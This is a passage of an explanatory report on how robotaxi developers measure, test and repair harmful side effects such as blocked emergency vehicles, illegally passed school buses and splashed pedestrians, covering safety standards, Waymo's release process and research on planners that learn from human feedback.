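| Splashing a pedestrian | Puddles with somebody in reach of the spray | Perhaps nobody, if the software doesn't register puddles |

Companies do sometimes publish such numbers. In its recall over left turns, Cruise reported one crash in more than 123,560 driverless turns of that kind. With only one crash, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 22,000 to one in about 5 million, but it is at least measured per turn. Waymo's figures for San Francisco's power cut allow a similar estimate. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals, so there were at most about 23 long stops at dark signals for every 100 crossed. The same stops would look negligible if they were spread over all the miles the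 fleet drives in a year.

### What a test leaves out

Companies use simulators partly because they can drive far more simulated miles than real ones, and repeat dangerous situations without hurting anybody. Many simulators replay scenarios that their designers prepared, which makes them good for checking known dangers and poor for estimating how often crashes happen. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that instead generates continuous traffic, so that unplanned situations can arise. Its developers ran about 6,000 episodes with the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and measured about one crash per 240 miles. That is roughly 2,000 times the human rate they used for comparison. (They tested only the planner, with perfect information about its surroundings, so the figure is no guide to commercial robotaxis.)

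A simulator like this can produce combinations of traffic that nobody thought of, but only from the things its designers put into it. If the simulated street has no standing water, no car will splash anybody there. The designers also decide what counts as a failure. A simulator that counts only crashes would not have flagged the Waymo cars that honked at one another in a parking lot while people nearby were trying to sleep.

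Tests on real streets avoid some of these omissions, but the employee in the driver's seat can cause others. When a firefighter waves at a test car, the employee can move it. The company then cannot know how long the car would have stayed there by itself, which is what matters to the fire crew after launch.

Test results from one city may not hold in the next. nuTonomy's cars had not encountered seagulls in Singapore before they came to Boston. According to Awan, Waymo's research found that human drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate in Boston, so the human benchmark also varies by city. Waymo says that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its hundreds of millions of miles contain little or no evidence about driving in snow. Cars also have few miles in a new city. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 92 million miles in Phoenix but under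 9 million in Atlanta. A problem specific to Atlanta that occurs once in 5 million miles would have appeared about twice.

People also react to the cars, but they have little to react to when only a small test fleet is on the road. Riley Walz's traffic jam, for example, could not have happened before Waymo opened its service to the public.

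## How do developers turn an incident into a design change?

When a company discovers a harmful behaviour after launch, it has to change software that is already driving passengers. The change itself can do harm. Waymo's cars, for example, began passing stopped school buses after an update. A company therefore needs a procedure that corrects one behaviour without making others worse. Waymo has published its procedure in detail, though outsiders can't check how closely the company follows it.

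### From a dented pickup to a new release

After two of its cars hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, Waymo sent new software to its whole fleet between 20 December and 12 January, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). The steps below come mostly from the company's published procedure, but they are applied to the pickup here as an illustration.

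Somebody has to notice the problem first. Collisions are hard to miss, but to find less obvious faults, Waymo uses software called the Critic, which searches driving logs for anything from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says engineers also learn about problems through feedback from riders and communities.

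Staff then decide how urgent the problem is. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release. One requires staff to rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. The bug behind the pickup incident would therefore rank well above one that could only dent a bumper, because the same wrong prediction at a higher speed could injure somebody. If a risk stays above "very low" after the company has tried to reduce it, staff must resolve it by a deadline. Meanwhile, a field safety team can suspend all or part of the service.

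Engineers reconstruct the event from the car's logs, much as the NTSB did for the Uber crash in Tempe. They need to know what the sensors detected, how the software labelled it, and where the software predicted it would go. In the pickup incident, they would check whether the software treated the two trucks as one moving object.

They also search the fleet's data for similar events, including ones that ended well. Other Waymo cars had presumably passed towed vehicles safely, and comparing those trips with the incident would help developers identify which detail caused the failure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the company generates better alternatives to the bad driving it finds and uses them as training data.

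Engineers next vary the scene in a simulator. They can change the pickup's angle and speed, and Waymo can use text prompts to change the weather or time of day in a recorded scene. The other vehicles need to react to what the car does, which they do in a closed-loop simulation but not in a replay of the recording. Suppose the new software brakes two seconds earlier than the old. In a replay, the driver behind keeps moving as recorded and hits the car.

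The result depends on whether the simulated driver reacts like a real one. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, claims a "realism score" of 99.7 per cent for its simulator. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, argues that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. This is sensible, though a high average score could still hide poor realism in rare scenes, which matter most after an incident.

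Before release, the new software must also pass tests unrelated to tow trucks. Waymo compares the software's predicted collision rate with those of earlier releases and checks how well it obeys traffic rules. One criterion covers some harms that happen without a crash, namely improper stops and delays to other vehicles, but there is no specific criterion for splashes or noise.

The specialists responsible for each criterion report to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to the company's Safety Board. The board can approve a release with limits on how many miles the fleet may drive and in which cities, and it sends the software out in stages. Staff then watch whether the cars perform as predicted. Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has sometimes led the company to block a release or restrict one already in use.

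Waymo's driving software, simulator and Critic all derive from one underlying AI model, although Waymo describes the Critic as a safeguard against the driving software "grading its own homework". If that model doesn't represent standing water, the car may splash people, the simulator may leave out the puddles, and the Critic may not flag a problem with the trip. People outside the company are a useful check because they don't share the model's gaps.

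### The scenarios nobody has thought of

The standard most relevant to side effects is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization. It covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car has broken but its specification is bad or its software and sensors perform too poorly. It excludes faults, which a separate standard covers, and cyberattacks. Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude nearly the same things from their definition of a side effect. ISO 21448 explicitly includes remote assistance where it can affect a car's decisions dangerously.

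ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car stops for an ordinary red light | The car has hit a towed pickup, and the company hasn't fixed the cause |
| **Unknown** | An odd situation that nobody tested, but the car handles well | An odd situation that nobody tested, and the car handles badly |

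The developer tries to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. An incident makes an unknown scenario known, and a successful repair then makes it safe. Simulation can also uncover unknown scenarios, without anybody getting hurt. According to ASAM's *EVOLVING LANDSCAPES OF COLLABORATIVE TESTING FOR ADAS & AD*, the developer needs evidence that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting an unknown, unsafe one is low enough.

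Developers can't count unknown scenarios directly, so they have to estimate how many remain. Favarò and colleagues suggest tracking how often new types of scenario with a high potential for injury appear. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, quantifies this. If a company has recorded *N* events, and *n*₁ types of event have each occurred exactly once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about *n*₁/*N*. With 200 events and 12 such types, the chance is about 6 per cent.

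The estimate depends on what counts as a type. Engineers will keep finding "new" types if they treat every angle of a towed pickup as different, but they will miss a real one if they group too much together. *Dynasto* (2026), a study of simulated testing, addresses this by removing near-duplicate failures and grouping the rest by the order of events, such as who braked or accelerated and when. Grouping failures this way also helps with repairs, because engineers can test a whole family of failures rather than only the scene reported in the news.

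Software updates can make a known, safe scenario hazardous again, so the unknown area doesn't steadily shrink as a fleet gains experience. ISO 21448 therefore has a chapter on what developers should observe and resolve once cars are in use.

### A claim that an incident can refute

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles from the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In a simple example from Koopman (2021), who led the standard's development, the claim is that the system avoids pedestrians. The argument is that it detects them and steers around them, or stops if it can't. Tests and simulations provide the evidence for each part of the argument.

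Since the argument in a safety case may be wrong, UL 4600 requires developers to monitor it with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines such an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the developer has to revise the argument as well as fix the car.

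The following example is invented:

- **Claim:** the cars do not hold up emergency vehicles.
- **Argument:** the software detects lights and sirens, the car moves aside, and a remote agent helps if it gets stuck.
- **Indicator:** the share of encounters in which a car delays an emergency vehicle by more than 15 seconds.
- **Threshold:** one in 1,000 encounters, over any 30 days.
- **Early warning:** more than 1 per cent of cars' requests for remote help wait longer than 30 seconds.

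Suppose the fleet meets 20,000 emergency vehicles in 30 days, and the city's dispatchers count 35 delays when the threshold allows 20. If the true rate were at the threshold, 35 or more delays would happen by chance in only about one in 670 such periods. The claim is therefore almost certainly false, and the company needs to find out which part of the argument failed. The early warning helps with that. During San Francisco's power cut, it would probably have gone off well before Waymo suspended its ride service.

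One incident is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, but it is harder to interpret when the claim allows for a few. The 2021 definition considers a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres and points out that a single incident may be the one the budget allows. But if the true rate matched the budget, a fleet would have only a 5 per cent chance of an incident in its first 5 million kilometres, so an incident that early should worry the company.

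UL explains that UL 4600 sets no pass or fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, which leaves the company to decide how much risk to accept. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* also omits Waymo's targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) found that earlier research didn't explain how to define these indicators or how to respond when one contradicts a safety claim. When a driverless car blocks an ambulance, the public therefore can't tell whether the event disproved one of the company's claims or fell within the level of risk the company had accepted.

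An incident also can't show that a safety case is wrong if the case makes no claim about that kind of harm. Under UL 4600, anything related to safety belongs in the safety case, but honking in a parking lot at night is mainly a nuisance, so the case could remain valid even if the noise keeps neighbours awake.

### Choosing a remedy

A developer can correct a harmful behaviour in several ways, and the quickest fix often doesn't last the longest. The dated examples in the table come from Waymo's statements and recall filings, and the other times are rough estimates.

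| Remedy | How fast it works | What new side effect it can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict where or when the fleet drives | Within a day, as when Waymo halted freeway driving on 19 May 2026 | Trips shift to other streets, and some people lose the service |
| Edit the map | Hours or days for one place | Cars rely on a map that has gone out of date |
| Teach the software a new category | Weeks; new software began to reach the fleet nine days after the towed pickup | Cars stop for harmless things that look similar |
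| Re-rank the software's aims | Weeks; 29 days from the Bay Area construction-zone incidents to the first updates | Cars neglect whichever aim has lost weight |
| Change what remote staff are asked | Days for new instructions, longer if the software has to change | Cars wait longer, or act on wrong answers |
| Change the surroundings or train emergency crews | Months or years | Public workers take on the company's work |

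A restriction gives engineers time, but it protects people only if the company knows where the danger will be. Waymo used restrictions for both floods and construction zones. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety engineer Koopman counts these and the school bus repair as three quick fixes that were followed by more incidents. He concludes that companies find such restrictions hard to manage because they keep running into conditions they didn't expect. A road agency's records may list a planned closure without showing that a crew has started work early.

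Map edits are similarly limited because they correct one place at a time. If a car hits a pole because the map lacks a road edge, adding the edge protects only that pole. Teaching the software to recognise a new category, such as smoke, applies everywhere, but it requires enough examples. If engineers train the software on smoke from burning buildings, the car might also stop for smoke from a barbecue.

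Re-ranking looks like the obvious remedy for a side effect in the narrow sense, but one weight may have to serve very different situations. Suppose a lorry has stopped on the freeway ahead, and a car that stays in its lane has a 20 per cent chance of a collision with a cost of 100. The expected cost is 20. If the penalty for entering a closed lane is 10, the car moves into it, which is dangerous if people are working there. Raising the penalty to 30 keeps the car out, but now it also stays behind the lorry when the closed lane is empty and would have been the safest place to go. The car needs to know whether anyone is in the lane, and a new weight can't tell it that. (The penalty itself can come from people's feedback instead of an engineer's judgement.)

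A subtler remedy is to change the question that remote staff answer. In Austin, the remote agent had to conclude whether the Waymo car was looking at a school bus with active signals. The agent could instead be asked whether the stop arm has folded back against the bus, with "can't tell" as an option that keeps the car stopped. This would probably prevent some wrong answers, but more cars would wait behind buses that are ready to leave.

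The last remedy in the table changes the world around the car. For example, a city can send electronic messages about active fires, and a company can teach firefighters how to move its cars. These measures help when a car is already stuck, but they shift part of the work of dealing with a side effect onto the people it harms.

Companies often combine remedies, as Waymo did for the construction zones. A combination is safer than any one measure, but its results are harder to learn from. If the incidents had stopped, nobody outside the company could have told which measure had stopped them.

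### Tests made from crash reports

Reconstructing a crash for a simulator takes experts a lot of work, so researchers have begun to automate it. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) started with 2,295 crashes from NHTSA's public reports on automated driving. It excluded 384 because the company had redacted the description, then kept only crashes in which each vehicle was going straight or turning, because the simulator could easily reproduce those movements. This left 235 crashes.

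A language model converted crash descriptions into simulated scenes in three steps. It rewrote each description to fit what the simulator could stage, turned the result into settings such as speeds and distances, and adjusted those settings to make the scene harder. Parashar and Fan sorted the crashes into 20 groups and built one scene for each group. They tested a simple formula that keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, rather than a commercial driving system.

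They report that 17 of the 20 scenes matched the basic facts of their group, such as the type of road and the direction of each vehicle. That count may be slightly too high. In another group, the other vehicle was supposed to be turning left, but the language model's description has it going straight.

The most interesting result is that the simulated car crashed in all four scenes with a work zone (one of the work zones was there by mistake), and in no others, before the language model had made the scenes any harder. Using the formula, the car reacted well to large vehicles but often hit cones. Only nine of the 235 recorded crashes happened in work zones, so a random sample of 20 would probably have included one or none. The researchers grouped the crashes first, which gave work zones more attention than their share of the records.

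The simulated car also braked early and swung back and forth to avoid vehicles that were still far away. A test that counted only collisions would not have penalized this behavior.

The method has limits as a way to learn from incidents. For one group, the original records contained no useful details, so the language model made up a plausible crash. The scenes are therefore tests inspired by real crashes rather than reconstructions of them. The simulator's restrictions also excluded reversing vehicles and other unusual movements, which are where a developer is most likely to find something new. The federal records omit blocked ambulances and illegally passed school buses unless there was a crash, so automation can't turn those records into tests for such behaviour.

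*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) works from crash diagrams as well as text, because a sketch can show where each vehicle was when the text doesn't. It points to another NHTSA database, with more than 2,500 detailed crash reports, as a source. City complaints, police videos and fire department reports could supply similar tests for harms that don't involve a crash, if someone recorded where the car was and what it should have done.

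### What would show that a repair worked?

At a minimum, a company can test the new software on the original incident. The software must pass this test, but passing is weak evidence that the repair works, since engineers may have fixed only that one scene. Tests on varied scenes give stronger evidence, especially if the engineers who wrote the repair haven't seen them. The company can also check whether the car now makes the opposite mistake, such as refusing to pass a school bus that has switched off its signals.

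The best evidence that a fix works comes from public roads, where a company can compare the rate of incidents per encounter before and after the fix. But that comparison can mislead if school holidays begin or the fleet moves to new areas in the meantime. A staged release allows a better comparison, because for a while some cars have the new software and others don't.

Suppose a company updates a randomly chosen half of its cars, and each half meets 10,000 stopped school buses over the next two weeks. The cars with the old software illegally pass 20, and the updated cars pass six. If the update had done nothing, a result at least this favourable to the new software would occur about once in 210 trials. Weather, holidays and traffic affect both halves alike, so they can't explain the difference.

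During a staged release, a company can compare updated cars with those still waiting for the update. It shouldn't leave a dangerous fault in half its cars just to get a cleaner experiment, but Waymo needed more than three weeks to update its fleet after the tow truck collisions and could have made this comparison without delaying any car's repair. The filing on construction zones describes what the new software does and when the cars received it, but it contains no failure rates from before or after the update.

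Koopman asks what has changed at Waymo that should make people trust its next quick fix, and whether the company made other quick fixes that the public never heard about because no news story or recall followed. His list of three failures doesn't show how often quick fixes fail, since a repair that works rarely attracts attention. Waymo could answer him by publishing every field repair, successful or not, with the number of encounters and failures before and after it.

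Staff also need to check whether the same cause is producing a problem in a new form. After Waymo's second update, the cars honked in the cul-de-sac instead of the parking lot, so a count of honks in the lot would have suggested that the problem was completely solved.

### Do lessons pass between companies?

A company can repair every car in its fleet within weeks, but its rivals' cars don't receive the repair. Rivals use different software, so they usually couldn't copy the repair even if they had it, but they could copy the test, which doesn't depend on how a car's software works. For example, a person in the test could touch the car and then disappear from view, and the car would pass only if it stayed still until somebody had established where the person was.

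Much of the information developers need is already public. Parashar and Fan worked from federal records and have published their code, so a robotaxi company could do the same with far better simulators. But companies had redacted the descriptions of about one in six of the crashes that Parashar and Fan started with. Waymo has offered its twelve approval criteria for others to use, which may spread good procedure. A rival would learn more from the scenes that Waymo's own cars once failed, but Waymo hasn't included those.

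Developers' record of turning incidents into design changes is discouraging so far. Cars from Uber in 2018, Cruise in 2023 and Zoox in 2025 kept moving or moved off with a fallen person under or beside them. The technical causes differed, but simulating a person on the ground near the wheels could have revealed the problem to both Cruise and Zoox. A recall requires repairs only from the company that files it, so Cruise's November 2023 recall did not require Zoox to run that simulation for its own cars.

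## How can a vehicle learn to avoid side effects from feedback?

In all the repairs described so far, engineers had to work out what had gone wrong and change the software, the map or the limits on the fleet. Researchers have also studied planners that learn from people's feedback which side effects to avoid. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) proposed a method that caps how much performance a planner may give up to avoid them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) described the method in full and tested it on a simulated car that splashes pedestrians.

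### Driving as a series of choices

The method treats driving as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices made one after another. The model has four parts:

- states, which describe the situation, such as the car's position and speed
- actions, such as "turn left" or "continue at low speed"
- transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state
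- rewards, which score each action in each state.

"Markov" means that the next step depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect from a given state onwards:

*V*(*s*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *V*(*s*′)

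Here *a* is the action that the policy gives for state *s*, *R* is its reward, and *T* is the probability that it leads to state *s*′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

If an engineer cares only about travel time, the reward for each action can be minus the time it takes. The policy with the highest value then takes the fastest route to the destination, and the state doesn't have to include puddles or the people beside them.

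Saisubramanian and colleagues keep this first reward and add a second one, a penalty for side effects that the planner learns from feedback. The two are hard to combine because the first is measured in minutes and the second in harms such as soaked coats, so they rank the task first and the side effects second. This is called a lexicographic ordering, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second.

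### What slack does

A strict ranking would achieve very little, because the planner would avoid a splash only if two routes took exactly the same time. Slack relaxes the ranking. Let *V*₁(best) be the highest value any policy can achieve on the task, and let *δ* be the slack. The planner chooses the policy *π* with the lowest expected side-effect penalty among all those that satisfy

*V*₁(best) − *V*₁(*π*) ≤ *δ*.

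Suppose a car has three ways to make a trip past a puddle. The table shows, with invented numbers, what the planner does with each one at three levels of slack.

| Plan | Time | Penalty | Slack of 0 minutes | Slack of 1 minute | Slack of 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast through the puddle | 10 minutes | 5 | Chosen | Allowed | Allowed |
| Slow down for the puddle | 11 minutes | 1 | Too slow | Chosen | Allowed |
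| Take a detour | 15 minutes | 0 | Too slow | Too slow | Chosen |

The first minute of slack reduces the penalty by four, while the next four minutes reduce it by only one. Many passengers would rather lose only one minute, but a planner with five minutes of slack takes the detour anyway. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method will use all of the slack even for a minimal improvement. They suggest showing users the results at several levels of slack, as the table does, and letting them choose.

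The usual alternative to slack is a weighted sum, as in the first puddle example, where the planner minimises time plus a weight *w* times the penalty. With the numbers in the table, the car drives fast if *w* is below 0.25, slows down if it is between 0.25 and 4, and takes the detour if it is above 4. At most reasonable weights, a weighted sum would therefore avoid the detour, which adds too much time for the penalty it avoids. But unlike slack, a weighted sum doesn't guarantee the passenger a limit on the delay, since a large enough penalty can justify a detour of any length.

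The researchers also show how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. The planner finds the best policy for the task, removes every action that causes a side effect, and finds the best policy again. The slack is the difference between the two policies' values, which in the example is 15 − 10 = 5 minutes. If no route remains after the removal, the side effect is unavoidable and somebody has to choose a slack. In their tests of unavoidable effects, the researchers used 15 per cent of the first policy's value, because the calculated slack had usually been within that range when the effects were avoidable. In the example, 15 per cent is a minute and a half, so the car would slow down.

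The published formula applies the slack one action at a time, letting each action fall short of the best available one by at most (1 − *γ*)*δ*. Even if every action falls short by that much, the discounted losses add up to *δ*, so the total never exceeds the slack. But with the *γ* of 0.95 used in the experiments, a slack of one minute would let any single action lose only three seconds. A planner that followed the rule strictly couldn't spend the whole minute at one puddle, even though the definition for whole trips permits it.

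### Six kinds of feedback

To learn the penalty for side effects, the planner collects feedback on some actions, fits a statistical model that predicts the penalty for the rest, and then plans again with the predictions. What the planner learns depends on the kind of feedback it receives.

| Feedback | What a person does | What the planner concludes | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | Scores randomly chosen actions | The penalty is the score | People struggle to give exact, consistent scores |
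| Approval | Accepts or rejects single actions | Rejected actions all have the same penalty | Hides differences in severity |
| Correction | Watches a drive, stops the car and names a better action | Every other action in that state is bad, and anything not interrupted is fine | Covers only places on the car's own route |
| Demonstration | Does the drive properly | Wherever the car's plan differs, it causes a side effect | Counts harmless differences as harms |
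| Ranking | Says which of two drives is better | The better drive has the lower penalty | Gives the order more reliably than the size of the difference |
| Exploration | Sets penalties in a simulator beforehand | The penalty is whatever the simulator returns | Finds only effects that the simulator contains |

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested all of these except ranking. In their strict form of approval, the person rejects every side effect, so the planner can't distinguish a few drops on an empty pavement from a soaked pedestrian. In the lenient form, the person rejects only severe side effects, so the planner never learns about the drops.

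Correction gives more information, because the person supplies a good action as well as rejecting a bad one. But if the person tells a car to slow down for a puddle, the planner treats moving to a dry lane as unacceptable too, although that might have been even better. Correction also requires somebody to watch the whole drive, which a driverless service is meant to avoid.

A planner can learn from a human driver's demonstrations without anyone supervising the car. However, a driver may move left before a puddle because she wants to turn left at the next junction, and the planner would wrongly learn that staying in its lane does harm. The planner also learns nothing about streets she didn't drive on.

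Ranking is popular elsewhere in machine learning because people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. A common model sets the probability that somebody prefers drive A to drive B at 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is how much better A is. If nine people in ten prefer the slower drive, *d* is about 2.2, and if 99 in 100 do, it is about 4.6. The model thus measures importance by how many people agree, so it can overrate a minor harm. For example, almost everybody would prefer a drive with one fewer honk, even though the honk isn't a serious harm.

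With exploration, the car tries random actions in a simulator and receives a penalty for bad ones. Nobody has to supervise it, and it can't splash a real person while it learns. But someone has to program the simulator to penalise splashing, so the car can learn to avoid only the side effects that its designers have already thought of.

### The car in the grid

The 2022 driving experiments used five simulated grids of 15 by 15 squares. A car moved up, down, left or right, and lost one point for a fast move and two for a slow one. Some squares had puddles, and some puddles had pedestrians nearby. Driving fast through a puddle brought a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 otherwise, but the car could always avoid splashing by slowing down. Each grid had its puddles, pedestrians, starting point and destination in different places, and the researchers averaged the results over 100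 trials.

With exact penalties or strict approval, 500 samples were enough to reduce the side effects substantially. Correction also needed few samples. Lenient approval did worse because the planner never learned about mild splashes. Demonstration was better than no feedback but didn't always minimise the penalty, even with more of it. The three exploration strategies, which tried a random action 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, worked about equally well. They explored mainly near the car's usual route, which the researchers suggest was often enough because those were the squares that mattered for the trip.

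The researchers then varied the slack between 40 and 100 per cent of the calculated minimum. More slack generally meant less splashing, and the cost of the trip changed only slightly.

These are good results for an easy problem. The planner had to learn the penalty from three features: whether the car was going fast, whether there was a puddle and whether there was a pedestrian. If each is a yes or a no, there are only eight combinations to learn, and 500 samples average more than 60 for each. A real street has far more features, and nobody tells the car which ones to use.

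In a further test, the researchers removed the puddle and the pedestrian from what the planner could learn from, leaving only the speed, and it became worse at avoiding splashes. Suppose one fast move in ten splashes somebody, with a penalty of 10. A planner that can use only speed would learn an average penalty of 1 for driving fast anywhere, which would discourage speed as much on a dry street as at a puddle. More feedback would make its estimate of that average more precise, but it still couldn't distinguish the two situations.

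### What passengers said they would tolerate

Saisubramanian's survey of users gives a rough idea of how much slack passengers might accept. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, give its percentages. They recruited 500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and invited 300 of them aged over 30 to the main survey, on the grounds that older participants are less likely to game it. After they discarded incomplete answers and any that took less than a minute, 180 remained for each of two subjects, a household robot and a self-driving car. (Saisubramanian's slides give 183.)

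About 88 per cent of respondents said they would tolerate a bumpy ride from a car that drives fast through potholes, but only 57 per cent would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. The average tolerance for the car's side effects was 3.17 on a scale from 1 to 5. Half said the side effects would not affect their trust in the car, while 43 per cent said their trust might suffer if the car did not improve over time.

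The survey also described a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. Of the participants, 92.5 per cent were willing to install it, and 62 per cent of those said they would pay $50 for it. No one actually had to pay, so these figures may overstate demand. Saisubramanian also found that people were more willing to accept a longer route from a car than a comparable loss of performance from a robot vacuum cleaner. She suggests this is because human drivers also take detours to avoid bumps.

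The survey asked only about harm to passengers, but the slack a car is given for puddles protects people outside it. If passengers chose that slack, they might set it to zero.

### Changing the street instead of the car

A car learns poorly from feedback about puddles if it can't represent them, and feedback can't eliminate a side effect that every route causes. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore propose changing the surroundings, which they call environment shaping. They mention that Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. Installing a better drain would be the equivalent change for the puddle.

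The method involves a car that plans only for its task and a "designer", such as a road authority, who can modify the street. The car shows the designer some sample trips. The designer estimates the harm they cause and, if it exceeds a tolerable level, picks the modification *ω* with the highest utility:

*U*(*ω*) = penalty before − penalty after − cost of *ω*.

The car then plans again on the modified map. If it can no longer finish its trip within its slack, or if the penalty hasn't fallen, the designer drops the change and tries the next one.

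Some changes to the environment affect only things that the car's planner ignores. A car whose planner ignores puddles will drive the same way after somebody fixes the drain, so its software needs no update or new tests. This is the main appeal of environment shaping, since software updates have repeatedly caused new problems.

The driving experiment used a grid of 25 by 15 squares with potholes. Moving fast over a shallow pothole had a penalty of 2, and moving fast over a deep one had a penalty of 5. The designer could lower the speed limit in an area, which counted 0.5 against the designer per pothole, or fill potholes, which counted 2 each. In the 2022 version, a designer who considered every modification eliminated the side effects after seeing ten sample trips. A designer who tried only four modifications reduced the side effects but didn't eliminate them. The car that learned from feedback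 failed because its state included only its position.

With several cars, the designer adds up the reduction in penalty for all of them and subtracts the cost once. In simulations with 10 to 300 cars, the benefit grew with the number of cars. The paper suggests that a lower speed limit may be best on a quiet road, while filling the potholes helps everybody on a busy one. That is sensible, but it doesn't quite follow from the formula. If both measures remove the same penalty, the cheaper speed limit scores higher however many cars use the road, because the formula leaves out the passengers' lost time until it exceeds their slack.

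Environment shaping leaves the work to the city, though pedestrians would benefit from better drains whoever is driving.

### Doubt, permission and lost options

Other methods are meant to avoid side effects without first collecting feedback on each one, and Saisubramanian and colleagues review several in their survey of the field.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) have the machine treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as a complete definition of it. Suppose engineers develop a reward for travel time in a dry city. It produces good driving there, but so would a reward that also forbids splashing, because there are no puddles. When the car meets its first puddle, it can't tell which of the two rewards matches what the engineers wanted, and a careful planner would slow down in case it is the second. The method is an attractive answer to distributional shift,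 in which a machine meets conditions unlike those of its training, but its inventors acknowledge that the inference doesn't scale to large, complex settings.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) have the machine ask for permission. The planner lists the features of its surroundings that it may not be allowed to change and first looks for a plan that changes none of them. If there isn't one, it asks a person which features it may alter. In a later version, the planner stops if it finds side effects unavoidable. Stopping or waiting for an answer is reasonable for a robot in a living room, but a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait can do more harm than the action it is asking about. Waymo's cars did something similar at dark traffic signals in San Francisco.

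A third group of methods penalises the machine for reducing what is possible afterwards. In relative reachability, the planner compares the current state with a baseline, often the state that would have resulted if the machine had done nothing. It adds a penalty for each state that the machine could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. If a car knocks down a utility pole, it can't return to any state in which the pole is standing, so the penalty is high. Attainable utility similarly penalises an action according to how much it changes the machine's ability to do a set of other tasks.

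These penalties are appealing because nobody has to list the harms in advance. But they suit driving poorly, partly because they mostly measure the machine's own options. A taxi that soaks a pedestrian can still reach every address in the city, so the penalty may miss the harm. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues object to this feature of earlier work and argue that a planner has to consider effects on others explicitly. They offer a more general formulation and test it in gridworlds. A version for driving might check whether a fire engine can still reach a fire.

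The other reason is the use of inaction as the baseline. Doing nothing is safe near a vase in a quiet room, but it may leave a car standing in a junction, and many of the harms in San Francisco and Wuhan came from cars that stood still. A planner that measures its impact against inaction would give a penalty of zero to a taxi that blocks an ambulance by standing still.

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared their slack method with a version of relative reachability that subtracts a weighted penalty from the task reward. In their grids, relative reachability did poorly however much feedback it had, but with perfect knowledge of the side effects it sometimes came close to the best possible result. This suggests that it was more sensitive than the slack method to errors in the learned penalties. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the researchers had to alter relative reachability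 to fit their problem.

### Several vehicles at once

All of these methods struggle when several vehicles cause harm together. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) addresses this case with an algorithm called RECON. Each machine first plans for its own task. RECON then calculates a penalty for their combined actions and, if it exceeds a set tolerance, divides it among the machines according to their share of the blame. Each machine then plans again, taking its own penalty into account.

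The division is the difficult part. Take the Waymo cars that honked at one another in a parking lot, and suppose that two honks at once are tolerable but three wake the neighbours. A simple rule would blame each car for the harm that its silence would have prevented. If three cars honk, any one of them could have prevented the harm, so each gets the full blame. If four honk, no single car could have prevented it, and none gets any. (This shows why blame is hard to divide in general and isn't a claim about the rule that RECON uses.)

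An operator that controls every car in the lot could give the whole fleet a new instruction without working out which cars were to blame. Blame matters more when cars from two rival companies hold up the same bus, because neither company controls the other's cars and each can say that the bus would have been late even without its own.

### Would it have helped on real streets?

The slack method suits the puddle example almost perfectly because the harm is mild, it follows directly from one action, and the car can finish its trip without causing it. Most of the documented incidents lack at least one of these features.

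The biggest obstacle is that some side effects are severe. Saisubramanian and colleagues say their approach doesn't suit safety-critical effects, because it puts the task first. In the worked example, with a slack of zero, the car would take the fast route whether the penalty for driving fast was 5 or 5,000. The method is therefore wrong for a stopped school bus, because no time saved justifies driving past it.

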